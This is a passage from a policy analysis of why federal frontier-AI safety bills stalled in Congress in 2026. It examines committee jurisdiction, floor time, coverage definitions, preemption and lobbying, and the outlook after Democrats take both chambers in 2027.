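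Under that second provision, the unpublished Senate bill would let officials block a model and leave the company to sue, while Anthropic's draft would require officials to win in court first. If a hearing took three weeks, the model would stay off the market during that time under the Senate bill but could stay on it under Anthropic's draft. A developer might reasonably fear that officials would block a safe model by mistake, but a model with downloadable weights could be on thousands of computers before a judge ruled.

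Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, which suggests that it found this part the hardest to defend.

The draft cannot easily explain why Congress had failed to act by then, because Politico published it 17 days after Cruz and Klobuchar announced the standstill. Cruz had blamed the lack of agreement between the parties. The public evidence shows that companies lobbied and what some of them wanted, but not that their lobbying stopped a particular bill from passing. The best circumstantial evidence is that Johnson described the companies' own principles when reporters asked about legislation.

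Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, thinks companies have an obvious incentive not to regulate themselves effectively. He asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily restrain themselves when they could maximize their share value instead. But a company preparing to sell shares might also welcome a clear federal rule, because investors dislike uncertainty about what the law will require. Schatz's argument supports mandatory standards better than it explains why Congress has not passed them.

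### Rival committees and regulators

Bills on frontier AI tend to fall under more than one committee. The House sent H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and left the Speaker to decide how long the second would have to consider it. Either committee could ask for changes, and a Speaker who opposed the bill would not have to hurry them.

In the Senate, Cruz had most of the power over S. 2938 because he chaired the Commerce Committee, to which the bill was referred. He was writing a competing bill with Thune and Klobuchar and had no obvious reason to spend committee time on Hawley's first. Hawley chairs a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which he used for a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30. Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 there, but the subcommittee could not send the bill to the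 floor because Commerce had jurisdiction over it.

Cruz also had trouble scheduling his own bill. He canceled a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess to focus on child safety legislation. In September he said the committee was "working hard" on another markup but questioned whether the parties could agree. Cantwell had given feedback earlier but was not part of his negotiations at that point. She has since presented her own framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The committee can send a bill to the floor without the support of Cantwell, its top Democrat, but that bill is less likely to attract the other Democrats it needs there.

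Sponsors also disagree about which department should regulate AI. S. 2938 would give the main role to the Energy Department, H.R. 9925 to the Commerce Department, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Department of Homeland Security. These choices reflect different ideas of what AI is. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with classified testing, while the Commerce Department already employs the government's AI evaluators at CAISI. Trahan defended her choice at a public event in September, saying oversight belongs "out in the open" and not "buried inside the national security apparatus."

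To get around some of these rivalries, Representative Ted Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, Solender reported. A select committee brings together members who would otherwise work on separate bills, but many such committees can only hold hearings and write reports. Unless the House gave this one power over legislation, a bill would still have to go through the existing committees.

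The division of power let one skeptical chairman decide which proposals advanced, though no sponsor seems to have publicly blamed a dispute over jurisdiction for a bill's failure.

### Floor time

In September 2026, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, told reporters he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote," citing the short work period and other priorities. Time is a constraint in the Senate because overcoming a determined opponent of a single bill can take several days of floor time.

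A shortage of time explains the failure of S. 3312 better than it explains the failure of the other bills. The Commerce Committee reported the bill in December 2024, when senators had about two weeks left in that Congress, including the holidays. Even a bill with broad support could easily have failed in that time. But the committee had voted on the bill in July, so it was partly responsible for the shortage.

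The evidence is weaker for 2026. The House was planning to vote on a bill about data centers and electricity prices in the same week that members were asking for AI safeguards, which shows that its leaders could find time for a related subject they considered urgent. Obernolte, the lead Republican on H.R. 9925, told Kight and colleagues he doubted that a longer September session would be "the catalyst" for AI legislation. Several senators told Roll Call that Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation much at their policy lunch that Tuesday.

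Warner's request is the clearest test of whether a lack of floor time is the obstacle, because unanimous consent takes only minutes. Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). His AI bill failed because a senator objected, and more floor time would not have removed the objection.

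Thune's inaction also suggests that lack of time was not the only obstacle. He was the lead sponsor of the bill that came closest to becoming law, and as majority leader since January 2025 he has had more control than anyone over what the Senate votes on, so he could have made time for it. More than twenty months later, he had still not reintroduced it.

### Whether definitions were ever the reason

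No leader or sponsor whose reasons are on record in 2026 said that a bill stalled because of its coverage test. Cruz objected to a board's power and the absence of preemption, Cantwell to weak standards, Johnson to regulation in general, and Barrasso to the schedule. Hawley and Blumenthal had to ask for a vote on S. 2938 a year after introducing it, but the public debate was about whether mandatory testing was wise rather than whether 10^26 was the right threshold.

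The history of S. 3312 suggests that members can settle disputes over definitions when they want to. The Commerce Committee rewrote almost every element of the critical-impact and high-impact definitions, clumsily in places, and then approved the bill by voice vote. Sponsors with aims as different as Romney's and Hawley's have also chosen the same compute threshold.

A definition was clearly a stated reason for stopping a bill in California, where Governor Newsom criticized SB 1047's focus on the largest models when he vetoed it. The nearest federal parallel is David Sacks's complaint in November 2026 that a 10^25 cutoff would burden smaller developers. Sacks was a former adviser by then and could not block a bill, but senators could easily take up his argument if a bill with a lower threshold reached the floor.

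Disputes described in other terms can also be partly about definitions. An argument over "how far to go" may include how many companies a bill should cover. Disputes over preemption certainly involve coverage, because a narrow federal definition leaves more models with no rules if states can't regulate them. The text of the most important bill of 2026 was never public, so Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar could have disagreed about its coverage without anyone outside the talks knowing.

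Members of Congress have not agreed on whether to regulate frontier AI, who should test it, or what should happen to state laws. Until they do, a bill's opponents have little need to argue about how it defines a frontier model. That argument probably becomes more important as the bill gets closer to passing, because companies near the threshold then have something definite to lose.

### The end of this Congress and the next one

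Several senators had hoped to act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the end of a Congress. Schatz thought Congress should focus on AI then, unless a catastrophe forced it to return earlier, and Cruz said a markup could happen only in that period. But Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame duck too. He planned to seek unanimous consent for a narrower bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government.

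On December 4, Congress had less than a month left in its session. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills, not including the Thune–Klobuchar bill. Much of Congress's attention to AI that week went to hearings about Nvidia chips that may have reached China.

Unpassed bills lapse on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Johnson and Thune will no longer set the House and Senate schedules, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who may replace him, wants strong federal standards and independent testing and resists preemption. House leaders will also be friendlier to AI regulation. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called in September for slowing the pace of AI development and has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing.

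Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate unless they change its rules, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stayed closer to the president than to Hawley. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed competition with China. A Democratic bill that leaves every stronger state law in place might therefore pass the House but stall in the Senate, where Republicans could demand preemption in return for their votes.

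A few Republicans have shown where a compromise might start. Thune said in September that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me", although he wanted them to be light. Hawley supports mandatory testing before deployment. Representative Celeste Maloy backs the SAFE AI Act, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. But these members support different bills with different regulators, and four Republicans would not be enough to override a veto.

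Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If it became law in June 2027, the delayed measures would start in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office.
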